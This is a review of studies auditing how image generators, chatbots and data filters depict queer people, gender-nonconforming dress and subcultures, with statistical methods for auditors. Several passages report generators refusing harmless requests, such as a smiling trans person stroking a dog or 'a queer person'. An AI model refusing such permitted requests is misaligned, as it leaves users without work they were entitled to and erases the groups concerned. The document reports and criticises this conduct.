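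Newer generators are better at unusual combinations of objects. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (Lei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models on 113 pairs of concepts that rarely occur together. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models scored 0.80–0.90 on rare pairs and 0.92–0.99 on common ones. In a separate test, prompts changed a law of nature and described what should happen as a result. Four commercial models scored 0.63–0.67 on these prompts, while the open ones scored 0.29–0.44. Current commercial generators therefore probably also handle a man in a dress better than DALL-E 2 did. But neither test involved gendered clothes, and DALL-E 2's results differed greatly between skirts and dresses, which are similar garments.

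Models can also fail to show requested traits other than clothing. *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025) includes pictures for "a woman with narrow lips" in which the women arguably have larger lips, and pictures for "a man with deep wrinkles" in which some men have no visible wrinkles. These are observations by eye rather than counts of how often such mismatches occur.

### How many images are enough

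Suppose an auditor finds a dress in 24 of 60 images for "a man in a dress" and in 57 of 60 for "a woman in a dress". These numbers are invented. The uncertainty follows from the usual formula for two proportions:

difference = 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55

standard error = √(0.95 × 0.05/60 + 0.40 × 0.60/60) = 0.069

95% interval = 0.55 ± 1.96 × 0.069, or about 0.41 to 0.69

Sixty images per group word are plenty to show that a gap exists, but too few to rank this generator against another with a gap of 0.45. To estimate a difference to within 0.10, whatever the frequencies, an auditor needs about 190 images per group word. Halving that margin to 0.05 takes four times as many.

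If none of 60 images shows a man in a dress, the true rate could still be near 5%, because a generator with that rate would produce 60 misses in a row about 5% of the time (0.95 to the power of 60). Zhang and colleagues found no dresses in 80 neutral images of men, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%, and the proportion of men who wear dresses in everyday photographs may well be lower than that. Their neutral images therefore can't show that men in dresses are underrepresented, although their explicit images do show failures to depict them on request.

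These calculations assume independent images. Five images from one prompt share a scene and tend to resemble each other, so 12 prompts with five images each provide less information than 60 different prompts with one image each. Dai and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole scenes when they calculate intervals. They also checked their results with new seeds, the numbers that set a generator's starting noise. Of 259 scenes that had leaned towards the stereotype with the first three seeds, only 66% did so with three new ones.

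For default output, Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, made 400 images for each of four neutral prompts with each of two commercial generators. Gemini Flash 2.5 Image favoured people who looked female and GPT Image 1.5 people who looked male, so one vendor's default is a poor guide to another's. (Balestri used automated face analysis, which has the problems described above.)

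Testing many garments also raises the risk of a false positive. With 15 independent comparisons and no real differences, there is a 54% chance that at least one 95% interval will exclude zero. An auditor should name the garments of most interest in advance or correct for the number of comparisons.

### How the results can still mislead

Replacing human annotators with software saves money but adds errors. Zhang and colleagues found that ranking their six results (three models, neutral and explicit) by CLIP similarity scores agreed only moderately with ranking them by human counts, with a Kendall's tau of 0.47. This was partly because CLIP's score for a garment depended on the wearer's gender. Even after an adjustment, the average score for jeans differed by 0.013 between women and men wearing them, about a third of the 0.040 difference between images with and without jeans. An auditor who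 relied on these scores could mistake CLIP's associations for the generator's.

Models that answer questions about images are more accurate than CLIP. Cho and colleagues measured 92% accuracy for BLIP-2 on clothes and similar attributes, against 79% for CLIP. Yet if BLIP-2's 8% error rate applied evenly, it would report dresses in about five of 60 images that contained none. Newer judges also disagree with each other. On the same neutral images, one of Dai and colleagues' two judges found neither trait in 42% of cases and the other in 60%. It is safest to use the same judge for every generator and have people check a sample that includes many men in dresses, since accuracy on conventional pictures may not carry over to them.

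Zhang and colleagues warn that DALL-E 2's vendor may have filtered or deliberately diversified its images, so their counts may not reflect the underlying model. A commercial service might also rewrite "a man in a dress" as "a man in a flowing robe" before generation begins. The counts would still describe what customers get, but an auditor couldn't tell from them whether the model itself was at fault. The auditor should record the date, the model version and any rewritten prompt that the service discloses. Refusals can also distort the results. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21% of Dai and colleagues' neutral requests, and a success rate based only on the returned images would leave those requests out.

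The most serious limitation is that checking for a visible dress doesn't measure whether the wearer is portrayed respectfully. Zhang and colleagues told annotators to concentrate on the garment and disregard whether the person looked right, so a man drawn as a clown in a dress would count as a success. Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) show in *Strike a POSE* how much a count can miss. They used four generators to make 50 pairs of images for each of 20 occupations. The images in each pair started from the same noise, and their prompts differed only in the word "man" or "woman". The generators nearly always drew the requested gender, but they more often showed men doing the job and women posing or idle.

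To test how a model shows dress that breaks gender norms, an auditor could generate "a man in a dress repairing a bicycle" and "a man in overalls repairing a bicycle" from the same starting noise. The auditor could then check whether the man in the dress is still repairing the bicycle, whether bystanders are laughing and whether his make-up is grotesque. Men who wear dresses should judge the overall portrayal, directly or through a tool such as a Community Scorer.

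### Measuring variety within a group

Frequencies, like Community Scorers, take no account of variety, so they can't detect caricature. To measure variety, an auditor can sort the images by a feature the prompt leaves open, such as age, build or style of dress, and calculate normalised entropy:

variety = −(sum of p × log p) / log K

Here K is the number of categories and p is the proportion of images in each. The result is 1 when the images are spread evenly and 0 when they all fall into one category. With four styles of dress, 15 images of each give a variety of 1, while 57 images of evening gowns and one of each other style give 0.18. *ContextBias* (Kolli, Emami and colleagues, 2026) uses 1 minus this quantity to measure how strongly generators repeat the same features for an occupation.

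The number doesn't identify the dominant category, so the auditor should report that too. A score of 1 isn't always the goal. Goths, for example, do wear a lot of black, so an even spread of colours would be wrong. A better target is the variety in a collection of photographs that members of the group consider representative. For open features such as age, comparing "a man in a dress" with "a man in a suit" also helps. If the men in suits are of all ages and the men in dresses are all 25, the generator has narrowed the group's age range.

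Categories can miss differences that nobody thought to list. The Vendi score, which Chakraborty and colleagues cite, uses the similarity between every pair of images to estimate the effective number of distinct images. For a set of 60, the score ranges from 1 if all the images are identical to 60 if they are all completely different. Differences in background also raise the score, so the auditor should crop the images to the person first.

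Changing the scene is another way to detect a fixed stereotype. Kolli and colleagues used four generators to make 66,240 images of 92 occupations in related and unrelated settings. Characteristic garments often stayed the same even in unrelated settings. An auditor could ask for a goth at a wedding, on a beach and at a supermarket, and count how often the same corset appears in all three.

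## What audits have found about queer people and subcultures

Most audits of how image models depict queer people use prompts with identity words such as "transgender" or "queer". These words don't specify anything visible, since a trans woman may look like any other woman. An auditor can check whether a picture of "a man in a dress" includes the dress, but for identity words auditors compare sets of pictures, for example to see whether adding "transgender" to a prompt produces more nudity or less realistic people.

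### Trans and nonbinary people in the generators of 2022

Ungless, Ross and Lauscher (2023), in *Stereotypes and Smut*, made this comparison with DALL·E mini, DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5. They put identity terms into ten templates. Five were bare phrases such as "A transgender person", and five came from real web captions, such as one describing a person at a corporate event. This gave 231 prompts, and each generator made four images per prompt. Six annotators labelled 984 of the images for nudity, flags, text or symbols, and how photographic they looked. When two annotators labelled the same 100 images, their agreement averaged 0.8 on Krippendorff's alpha, but was only 0.56 for flags.

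The baseline prompts used unmarked words such as "man" and "woman". Web captions seldom mention that someone is cisgender (not trans), so a generator learns these words almost entirely from pictures of cisgender people. Annotators saw nudity in 12% of images for trans terms and 14% of images for "two-spirit", significantly more than in the baseline images. Some Indigenous people in North America use "two-spirit" for genders other than man and woman. Flags appeared in 18% of images for "queer", and text or symbols appeared in 28% of images for nonbinary terms.

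The flag result is the strongest statistically (p < 0.001). The nudity results are weaker (p = 0.016 for trans terms and 0.009 for two-spirit), and the result for symbols (p = 0.038) could easily be due to chance, given how many groups and features the researchers compared. Nudity also appeared in 8% of images for explicitly cisgender terms. The researchers suspect that the letters "gender" in "cisgender" caused this, so part of the nudity for "transgender" may have the same cause.

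Some faults were obvious without counting. All three generators tended to draw two-spirit people as pairs of cartoonish figures in an approximation of traditional Indigenous dress. They often gave trans women beards or other features that people usually read as masculine. Ungless and colleagues point out that some trans women do look like this and that there is nothing wrong with it. But the generators showed so few other trans women that the result was a caricature. Most images, whatever the term, showed only white people.

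The safety filters blocked harmless requests and let explicit images through. Stable Diffusion replaced suspected sexual images with a black square, most often for "transgender", but still produced graphic pictures of genitals. DALL·E 2 refused several requests for a smiling trans person stroking a dog on a couch, but accepted the same scene with "man", "woman" or "person". The researchers think the word "stroking" next to a trans term triggered the refusal.

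Ungless and colleagues then asked 35 non-cisgender people, all with some knowledge of AI, to rate seven ways a generator could handle these terms. The most popular by far was training it on more images of non-cisgender people. Respondents strongly disliked ignoring the identity term, ignoring it but adding a flag or pin to the picture, and attaching a warning that the result might offend. Leaving the generator unchanged was also fairly unpopular, though a few people preferred it. The researchers didn't ask about refusing requests altogether, but they infer that respondents would have rejected that too, because so many objected to not being represented.

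Even the favourite option worried some respondents, who feared that a labelled collection of pictures of trans people could put those people at risk. In four follow-up interviews, participants objected that warnings would link their community with offensiveness, and asked for the community to be involved at every stage. Respondents also wanted to be able to customise the images, which makes sense for words like "nonbinary" that don't specify a person's appearance. However, 30 of the 35 respondents were white, 34 lived in North America, Europe or Australia, and none of the four interviewees was a trans woman.

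### Purple hair, stock portraits and refusals

In April 2024, WIRED published Reece Rogers's *Here's How Generative AI Depicts Queer People*. According to *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (2025), a study of queer artists, the article reported highly stereotyped pictures from DALL-E 3, Midjourney and OpenAI's video generator Sora, with purple hair as the standard example. Xtra Magazine quotes the article's description of lesbians with "nose rings and stern expressions" and of gay men with "killer abs". Many queer people do have purple hair or nose rings, so the complaint is again that the generators repeat these features too often. Neither account gives the number of images, so the test shows that these generators produced the stereotype but not how often.

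The same look appeared in an official document that month. The Cass Review, which NHS England had commissioned on healthcare for trans young people, included a portrait of a child with short pink hair. PinkNews' *Cass report used AI-generated image of gender non-conforming child* (2024) traced the portrait to Adobe Stock, a picture library, where the image's title described a "non-binary teen" and labelled it as generative AI. The review did not disclose that any of its images were generated. Its team confirmed to 404 Media that some were, and explained that it had tried to avoid pictures that could identify anyone (*Review Used By UK to Limit Gender Affirming Care*, 2024).

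That is a reasonable aim, since a photograph could expose a real trans child. But the substitute came from a series of 35 pictures in which, 404 Media found, everyone with pink or purple hair was labeled "nonbinary". The series also showed nonbinary teenagers only with other nonbinary teenagers. Sourojit Ghosh, a researcher who had studied how Stable Diffusion depicts a "person", told the site that such images could make young people think there is a "correct" way to look trans or nonbinary.

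The generator was only partly responsible for this. Whoever made the series wrote the prompts, picked the results and added the labels, and the review's team then chose one of the pictures. A seller who thought pink hair would sell could have produced the same stock page even with a generator that drew nonbinary teenagers with many kinds of hair. The case also shows how a caricature can spread beyond the person who typed the prompt. PinkNews found many similar pictures by searching Adobe Stock for "non-binary teenager", so a designer looking for an illustration would have had trouble avoiding them.

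Some requests produced no picture. Ev Nichols wrote in Autostraddle that Microsoft Copilot, using DALL-E 3, refused to draw "a queer person", and that the news team at the journal *Nature* had noticed the same thing. Nichols guesses that the designers blocked "queer" because of its history as a slur, although many people now use it to describe themselves. Polyester's *Is It Possible To Make Queer AI Art?* describes an image service that blocked "dominatrix" and "kinky" but often drew men shirtless without being asked. These are individual experiences with services that change frequently, so they can't show how common refusals were or whether current services still refuse the same words.

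### What newer generators do

*Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* tested two newer open generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and F-Lite. The researchers used GPT-4 to list positive, negative and neutral adjectives for features such as eyes, noses and skin, then combined them with "man", "woman" and "non-binary person" to generate 5,984 images. They selected 1,200 of these for rating by 60 social media users in the UK, with three raters per image. They had invited both women and nonbinary people, but the table of participants lists only women, so apparently no nonbinary people rated the images.

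Raters placed 86.5% of the people in the three lightest of six skin types and 74% in the 18–34 age range. They put 22% of the images on the sexualised half of the scale, although F-Lite's developer had trained the model only on images marked safe for work. They judged nonbinary people from negative prompts, such as one asking for large ears, to be younger than the women and more sexualised than women from neutral prompts.

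The study presents this combination of youth and sexualisation as a particular problem for nonbinary people, but its comparisons support only part of that claim. Raters also found images of men from both positive and negative prompts more sexualised than images of women from neutral prompts, so the sexualisation was not specific to nonbinary people. The generators did not consistently remove "ugly" features, although the researchers had expected them to; images of women from negative prompts matched their prompts better than images of men from either positive or negative prompts.

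*Exclusive Flux* (2025), by Vonderhaar, Taylor and colleagues, has the most detailed count of queer couples. The researchers made 160 images for each of 30 prompts, all of which asked for a photo of a romantic couple or group. Sixteen prompts changed the setting, nationality, age or family situation without mentioning sexuality, and the other 14 used LGBTQ+ terms. The researchers then sorted the couples by how they looked. The table gives some of the results as percentages.

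| Couple requested | Two men | Two women | At least one nonbinary-looking person | A man and a woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "romantic couple" | 0.0 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 96.9 |
| "romantic couple at a Pride Parade" | 6.9 | 10.6 | 7.5 | 75.0 |
| "romantic gay couple" | 79.4 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 17.5 |
| "romantic lesbian couple" | 0.0 | 74.4 | 1.3 | 24.4 |
| "romantic queer couple" | 35.6 | 0.6 | 6.3 | 57.5 |
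| "romantic same-sex couple" | 8.8 | 5.0 | 3.8 | 82.5 |
| "romantic same-gender couple" | 0.6 | 4.4 | 2.5 | 92.5 |
| "romantic non-binary couple" | 6.3 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 85.6 |

In the first row, which covers default output, none of the 160 couples consisted of two men, but a true rate of nearly 2% could give that result by chance. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know the right percentage, but they argue that it should be above zero.

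Prompts for "gay" or "lesbian" couples worked about three-quarters of the time, but when the prompt said "same-sex", the generator reverted to a man and a woman in 82.5% of images. Many of the "same-sex" images were also pornographic, perhaps because the generator responded to the word "sex". "Same-gender" reduced the pornography but produced even more couples of a man and a woman. A user who tried only the more formal "same-sex" might have concluded that the generator couldn't draw gay couples.

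The 85.6% figure for "non-binary" is not an error rate, because the researchers sorted people by conventional appearance. A nonbinary couple would count as heterosexual if one of them looked like a typical man and the other like a typical woman. A clearer result is that about 98% of the people who looked nonbinary were masculine-looking people in feminine clothes. Women in masculine clothes hardly appeared under the "non-binary" label. A generator that follows this pattern can produce the combination that Zhang and colleagues' garment audit found so rare in 2022, but it does so as a formula for one identity.

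Men in gay couples were also sexualised more often, with 54.4% partly or fully nude, compared with 14.7% of men in heterosexual couples. But Vonderhaar and colleagues tested Fluxmania V, a modified version of Flux that its creator shares on CivitAI, rather than a standard Flux model. The creator's changes may account for some of the nudity, so the study's conclusions about "Flux" are broader than its evidence supports.

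Commercial generators may behave differently, but audits of them often reveal little about queer people. In Balestri's test of neutral prompts on Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5, classification software labeled more than 96% of the people as white. Wording again had a large effect. GPT Image drew men in 99% of images for "a human being" but women in 72.5% of those for "someone". The software assigned every face to one of two genders, so the audit could not record anyone as androgynous.

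Balestri also noticed that the women often wore visible make-up and the men seldom did. The generators might leave out men who wear make-up, or the software might equally have classified some men wearing make-up as women. Human raters who recorded make-up separately from gender could distinguish these explanations.

### How much is known about subcultures

Ungless and colleagues varied identity terms, Vonderhaar and colleagues varied descriptions of couples, and Balestri varied words for a human being. None of them asked for goths, punks, drag performers, furries, cosplayers (people who dress as fictional characters) or followers of Japanese street fashion, so their studies don't give a rate for these groups.

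Butch and femme, the masculine and feminine styles of lesbian culture, are the only pair of subcultural styles with a count. Across all 30 prompts, Vonderhaar and colleagues found 359 couples of two women, and both women were femme in 348 of them. This surprised the researchers, because the usual stereotype pairs a butch woman with a femme one. The result is good evidence of omission, at least for this version of Flux. But no prompt asked for a butch woman, so the study doesn't show whether Flux would have drawn one on request.

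Other evidence is anecdotal. Xtra Magazine describes Instagram accounts full of generated gay men with chiselled bodies, often in pairs so alike that the writer calls them "boyfriend twins". A customer of Adobe Stock made a similar complaint about its generated gay and lesbian couples. In both cases people chose which images to publish, and the artists on Instagram may have wanted that look. Muscular men in uniform have a long history in gay erotic art, so an image can follow a subculture's own tradition and still narrow how the public sees gay men.

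The evidence on kink is the list of words that Polyester's writer found blocked, so we can't tell from it how the generator would draw a leather outfit if the filter allowed it. Piercings appear in the stock portraits of nonbinary teenagers and in WIRED's images of lesbians, but as a shorthand for being queer. Those images don't show whether a generator can faithfully draw someone with facial tattoos or stretched earlobes.

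The closest result on Black hairstyles is indirect. *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* gives "frizzy hair" as an example of a trait in its negative prompts, and raters found women generated from negative prompts more sexualised than women generated from neutral ones. "Frizzy" is neither a hairstyle nor specific to Black people, so this result can't show how a generator draws locs, braids or an afro. A direct test would name each style, include men and women of several ages, and ask people who wear the style whether the hair looks right.

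In the results for couples, the generator followed everyday words better than formal ones, and a familiar identity better than a less familiar one. If the same holds for subcultures, "goth" should work better than "drag king", and insiders' terms for particular goth styles should work worst. Changing one phrase at a time, as Vonderhaar and colleagues did, would be an easy way to test this prediction.

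### Stories, songs and descriptions of photographs

Caricature in text affects what happens to people as well as how they look. In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT for stories about buying a car, going through college, applying for jobs and general life experiences. They generated 40 stories for each of four main characters: a man, a woman, a nonbinary person and "a person". They used the free version of ChatGPT 3.5 in early 2024, so the results describe an older model.

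The men's troubles included unemployment (8 mentions) and rejection emails (7), and the women's included shortage of money (9). In the nonbinary stories, the most frequent trouble was misgendering (13), and the characters often set out to promote inclusion. One character, Jordan, even liked a car because its flexibility reflected a fluid self. Clothes occasionally caused trouble, as when "the binary constraints of appropriate clothing" clashed with another character's identity. The women's stories also praised resilience. The word appeared 27 times in them and 21 times in the nonbinary stories.

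When the prompt specified only "a person", the character was "she" in 22 stories, "he" in 15 and had no pronoun in three, and no story used "they". With only 40 stories, the true rate of "they" could still be as high as 7%, so its absence is weak evidence of omission. The evidence of caricature is stronger, because the difference in plots appeared in stories whose prompts explicitly asked for a nonbinary character.

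Gaba and colleagues showed some of the stories to 25 people, nine of them nonbinary or transgender. Many of the nine found the nonbinary stories condescending, and one objected to "reducing the identity of a non-binary person to a struggle". A woman in the study said that nonbinary people are "not a mythical creature". Two of the eight men saw nothing wrong with the stories, and described one as realistic or as having a perfect plot.

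Removing gender from the story did not satisfy everyone either. Some nonbinary participants liked the "person" stories because they made fewer assumptions, while others felt left out by them. Participants suggested that ChatGPT give characters of every gender equal depth and ask clarifying questions. Asking questions resembles the customisation that Ungless and colleagues' respondents wanted, since both let the user decide how much an identity should matter, such as whether a nonbinary character faces misgendering or just buys a car.

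Evidence on later language models is similar. *I had nobody to turn to* (Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites Ostrow and Lopez's *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025) among the studies that found narrow or stereotyped depictions in text. It cites Tint's *Guardrails, not Guidance* (2025) among those that found responses to LGBTQ+ language that were stereotyped or treated heterosexuality as the norm. It also summarizes a 2025 study by Scheuerman and colleagues as showing that a language model can seem to affirm trans people while repeating subtler forms of prejudice.

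Hobbs and colleagues cite Weber and McLeod's *Sounds Queer* (2026), an audit of LGBTQIA identities in generated songs, as another case of narrow or stereotyped portrayal. They report the direction of these findings but not their size. In their own survey, some LGBTQ+ participants thought chatbots might be less biased than the people they knew offline. Those participants were referring to advice on health and relationships, but a chatbot could give a trans user good advice and still write the same trans character in every story.

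Models that describe photographs can impose a gender on real people. Glazko and Mankoff (2025), in *Prompt injections as a tool for preserving identity in GAI image descriptions*, gave three tools a photograph of a nonbinary colleague in a gender-neutral suit and glasses. GPT-4o, Gemini and the Be My Eyes app, which describes images for blind people, mostly called the person a woman. Gemini began with neutral words but did not keep using them when asked for a story, a biography and an introduction. One photograph can't establish an error rate. Nobody can see from a picture that someone is nonbinary, but "a person in a suit and glasses" would have been accurate without guessing the person's gender. Such guesses matter more now that developers use these models to caption training data.

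### Edits to photographs of real people

An image editor that changes photographs according to written instructions can fail in a new way, by altering parts of a person's appearance that the user expected to stay the same. In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested three recent open editors (FLUX.2-dev, Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit) on 84 portraits, one for each combination of seven racial groups, two genders and six age groups. They wrote 20 instructions, ten asking for an occupation, such as a doctor or a cleaner, and ten for a sensitive trait, such as pregnancy or using a wheelchair. Applying every instruction to every portrait with each editor produced 5,040 edited portraits.

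The study distinguishes two failures. In soft erasure, the editor returns a picture but hardly makes the requested change. For example, when asked to show someone as a wheelchair user, it might return the same portrait with no wheelchair. In stereotype replacement, the editor makes a change nobody requested, such as altering the person's apparent race or gender while adding a cleaner's uniform. Two AI models scored each result from 1 to 5 for how well the edit succeeded and for changes in race, gender, skin tone and age. A success score of 2 or less counted as soft erasure, and a race or gender score of 3 or more counted as stereotype replacement.

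The editors lightened the person's skin in 62–71% of results. The rate was 72–75% for Indian and Black people and 44% for white people, so the editors seem to brighten portraits in general, with a stronger effect on darker skin. They also changed the person's apparent race in 14% of edits for Indian people and 1% for white people.

Thirty human raters checked 1,000 of the results. They confirmed that the change in skin tone differed between racial groups, but they saw much less lightening overall than the AI judges did. On a scale where 3 means no change, the human averages for the three editors were 3.18–3.22, compared with 3.46–3.64 from the AI judges on the same images. The human raters also rated the edits as less successful, giving Step1X-Edit 2.97 compared with the AI judges' 3.90. The automatic scores therefore probably underestimate soft erasure.

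Seo and colleagues then tried a simple remedy. They had a model describe the original portrait's visible features, such as skin tone, facial structure and hair, and put this description before the instruction. They avoided racial labels, which might have introduced stereotypes. With FLUX.2-dev, the editor whose results had drifted most, they report that the race-change score fell by 1.48 points for Black people, 1.23 for Indian people and 0.06 for white people.

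A reduction is plausible, but its reported size is hard to reconcile with the study's other figures. FLUX.2-dev's average race-change score was 1.62 before the remedy, and the lowest possible score is 1, so the average could fall by no more than 0.62. Yet the reported reductions for the seven groups average 0.87. Until someone repeats the experiment, it is safer to conclude that describing visible features can help than to rely on the exact amounts.

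The main test offers little evidence about gender expression. The portraits are labelled only "male" or "female", the score measures changes in apparent gender, and none of the 20 instructions concerns dress or make-up that departs from gender norms. A man who wears eyeliner might ask an image-editing model to put him in an office and get back a picture without the eyeliner. The edit could still get a perfect gender score, because he would look like a man in both pictures.

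An auditor could easily adapt the protocol by starting with portraits of consenting people whose hair, make-up or jewellery is nonconforming, requesting ordinary changes such as a new background, and counting which features survive. The remedy might work well here, because it puts visible details such as "black lipstick and a shaved head" into words. The people in the portraits should check the description first, since a model that misclassifies a nonbinary person as a woman could include that error in the instruction.

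### What improved and what changed form

No study described above ran the same identity prompts on both 2022 and 2026 generators, so any comparison over time is rough. The clearest improvement is in realism. Ungless and colleagues often got cartoonish figures when they asked for two-spirit people, while by 2025 a version of Flux produced photographic gay and lesbian couples about three-quarters of the time when the prompt used those words. Realism may still be unequal, though. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, raters found images of nonbinary people less realistic than images of men when both came from neutral prompts.

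Default output shows no comparable sign of improvement. Most images in the 2022 test showed only white people, and the two commercial generators that Balestri tested in 2026 depicted white people more than 96% of the time. The studies used different prompts and methods, so they can't show whether the problem got worse, but it had not disappeared by 2026.

Stereotyped markers seem to have changed more than they have declined. Flags and symbols were common in 2022, followed by purple hair in the 2024 reports and, in the 2025 test of couples, men in feminine clothes as the standard nonbinary person. Sexualisation also persisted, first as nudity in images for trans terms and later as nudity in images of gay men. A photographic stereotype may do more harm than a cartoonish one because it can appear in a newspaper or official report without readers noticing.

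Reversion has also become harder to spot. A user who asks for a gay couple will notice if the model replaces one of the men with a woman. Slightly lighter skin in an edited portrait is easy to miss, and viewers may never have seen the original.

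## How data collection and filtering remove small groups

Audits of generated images can show that a look is missing, but not at which stage it was lost. For example, photographs of drag kings may never have been in the crawl, their captions may not mention drag, or a filter may have removed them before training. If the dataset is open, an auditor can count images and captions to tell these cases apart.

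### Following a group through the data

The count takes four steps:

1. Search the unfiltered crawl for the group's names, including slang, and look at a sample of the matches. A search for "gothic" will find a lot of cathedrals. In *Who's in and who's out?*, the researchers had to set aside the words "black" and "white", because in captions they mostly described clothes.
2. Check whether captions name the group. Start from photographs of members, search for similar images, and count how many of those have a caption that mentions the group. Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026), in *MONET*, released an open dataset with indexes that make this kind of search possible.
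3. Calculate each filter's pass rate (the pairs it keeps divided by the pairs that enter it) for the group and for a comparison group.
4. Count the different pictures that remain, and test whether that is enough for the model to draw the look.

Pass rates multiply, so several modest differences can add up to a large one. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Stage | Pass rates ("man" / "drag king") | Captions with "man" | Captions with "drag king" |
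|---|---|---|---|
| Crawl | – | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Similarity filter | 30% / 20% | 300,000 | 400 |
| Sexual-content filter | 98% / 80% | 294,000 | 320 |
| Aesthetic filter | 10% / 5% | 29,400 | 16 |

Captions with "man" outnumbered captions with "drag king" by 500 to 1 in the crawl and by more than 1,800 to 1 in the filtered training set. *Who's in and who's out?* calls this "exclusion amplification", meaning that a group that was already scarce loses a larger share of its data than other groups do.

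In real pipelines, some filters remove far more data than others. Aubin and colleagues began with 2.9 billion image-text pairs and ended with 103.8 million. In their two largest sources, a minimum size and a minimum aesthetic score of 5.0 together left about 91 million of 2.85 billion images, or 3%. All the later checks, including those for sexual content, duplicates, banned sources and watermarks, removed only 14% of the merged pool. The published totals don't separate the effects of the size and aesthetic filters, but an auditor of a pipeline like this should look at those two first.

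### An audit of a beauty score

*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) audits the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a widely used model that scores how attractive an image is. LAION used it to select about 1.2 billion English-captioned images that scored at least 4.5, and Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on them. Researchers often fine-tune generators on a subset of roughly 625,000 images that scored 6.5 or higher.

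The audit asked whether captions in the strict subset mention certain groups more or less often than chance predicts. Its measure is pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI = log (share of captions with the word in the strict subset / share in the whole selection)

The strict subset contains about one image in 1,900. If a word appeared in 190,000 captions across the whole selection, about 100 of those captions would be in the subset by chance. The word's pointwise mutual information (PMI) with the subset is 0 if the subset contains that many, positive if it contains more and negative if it contains fewer.

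"Woman" and "women" had the highest PMI of all the identity words. Captions that mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people were more likely to fall below the threshold. The counts for some of these words were tiny:

| Word in caption | Images scored 6.5 or higher | Per 100,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| woman, women | 15,706 | 2,513 |
| gay | 102 | 16 |
| lesbian | 20 | 3 |
| transgender | 9 | 1.4 |
| bisexual | 2 | 0.3 |
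| non-binary | 0 | 0 |

The count shows how many examples remain, while the PMI shows whether the threshold made the word scarcer than it already was. "White" and the forms of "Latino" had the same PMI, −0.95, but "white" still appeared in 9,617 captions, compared with 26 for the forms of "Latino". The PMI is also unreliable for a word with only two captions, since one more picture would change it substantially.

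Taylor and colleagues also scored 249,351 images of objects in the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, including 8,124 from its Costume Institute, which collects dress. Seven costume images scored 6 or higher, when a proportional share would have been 107. None reached 6.5, but that alone is weak evidence, because only 177 of all the scored images did, and a proportional share would have been about six.

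The predictor gave low scores to three-dimensional objects in general, including arms and armour, so this result doesn't show that it penalises unusual clothes. A photograph of someone wearing the same dress might score much higher. Still, the median costume image scored 4.94, so a pipeline that used this predictor with a cut-off of 5.0 would discard more than half of the costume images.

The predictor also gave realistic art higher scores. In a collection of 81,444 artworks, 4.9% of portraits scored at least 6.5, compared with 0.6% of illustrations and no abstract paintings. Much furry art is drawn, so this could lower its scores. However, DeviantArt, a website where independent artists post their work, was among the 25 most common sources of images in the strict subset.

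### Where the scores came from

Christoph Schuhmann, LAION's founder, built the predictor alone. He said in a video that he chose its design and mix of training data according to his own taste. The predictor converts CLIP's numerical representation of an image into a score. He trained it on 428,632 images that people had rated from 1 to 10.

About 60% of these images came from an English-language contest site for photographers, which researchers had scraped in 2012. Another 34% were AI-generated pictures rated by 294 AI enthusiasts, the 50 most active of whom supplied 87% of the ratings. The remaining 6% were pictures containing logos, rated by 18 volunteers. The contest photographs had about 210 votes each, but most of the other images had only one, so each of those scores reflected a single person's taste.

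Contest voters judged how well a photograph did within a theme, such as skyscapes, and those in themes with a negative mood, such as fear, tended to score lower. The predictor treats all these scores as if they measured beauty on one scale. A sombre goth portrait might therefore lose points for its mood, though Taylor and colleagues did not test this.

Averaging the votes removed more information. The researchers who collected the contest photographs kept the full spread of votes, because it is hard to tell what a model measures when it is trained on scores without context. They found that the photographs that divided voters tended to be "non-conventional". Schuhmann trained only on the mean. Suppose half the voters give a portrait of a drag queen 9 and the other half give it 3. Its mean is 6, so a threshold of 6.5 excludes it, while a picture that everyone gives 7 passes.

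The audit relied on words in captions, which don't always identify the people pictured. A portrait of a trans woman with the caption "woman in a red coat" counts under "woman", and a caption with the word "gay" may belong to a picture of a courthouse. The audit also compared only images that had already scored at least 4.5, so it can't show whom that first threshold removed. Its identity words included no subcultures. Taylor and colleagues also didn't train one generator with the filter and another without it, which would directly measure the filter's effect on generated pictures.

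Whether the audit applies to current commercial generators is also uncertain, because their developers seldom disclose their data. The 2024 model card for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large mentions only "synthetic data and filtered publicly available data". A developer may use a different predictor or none. But the same question about pictures that divide people applies to any score based on average appeal, and to reward models.

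### Word lists and other text filters

Text filters have a longer history of audits. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined C4, a large collection of web text for training language models. C4's makers had deleted every document containing any word from a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep those words out of a search engine's suggestions. Of the identity words that Dodge and colleagues checked, those for sexual orientation were the most likely to be filtered out.

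*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* examined the documents that a blocklist of words had removed from C4, a dataset of web text used to train language models. It grouped 100,000 of the deleted documents by topic and found that only 31% were in largely sexual groups. Others dealt with medicine, science or law. In a hand-checked sample, 22% of the deleted documents that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were harmless, and several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the deleted documents with these words were sexual or offensive, but the blocklist also removed ordinary writing about gay life. The blocklist deleted 42% of documents that a language model classified as African American English and 6% of those it classified as white-aligned English.

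*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav et al., 2026) tested the same word list on newer web text. The list flagged 77% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people. The comparison covered only sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged, so these are not removal rates for all writing about trans people. A different list, made up of slurs, contains no vocabulary specific to trans people, so it flagged a slightly smaller share of sentences that mentioned transgender people (3.5%) than of those that mentioned cisgender people (5.7%).

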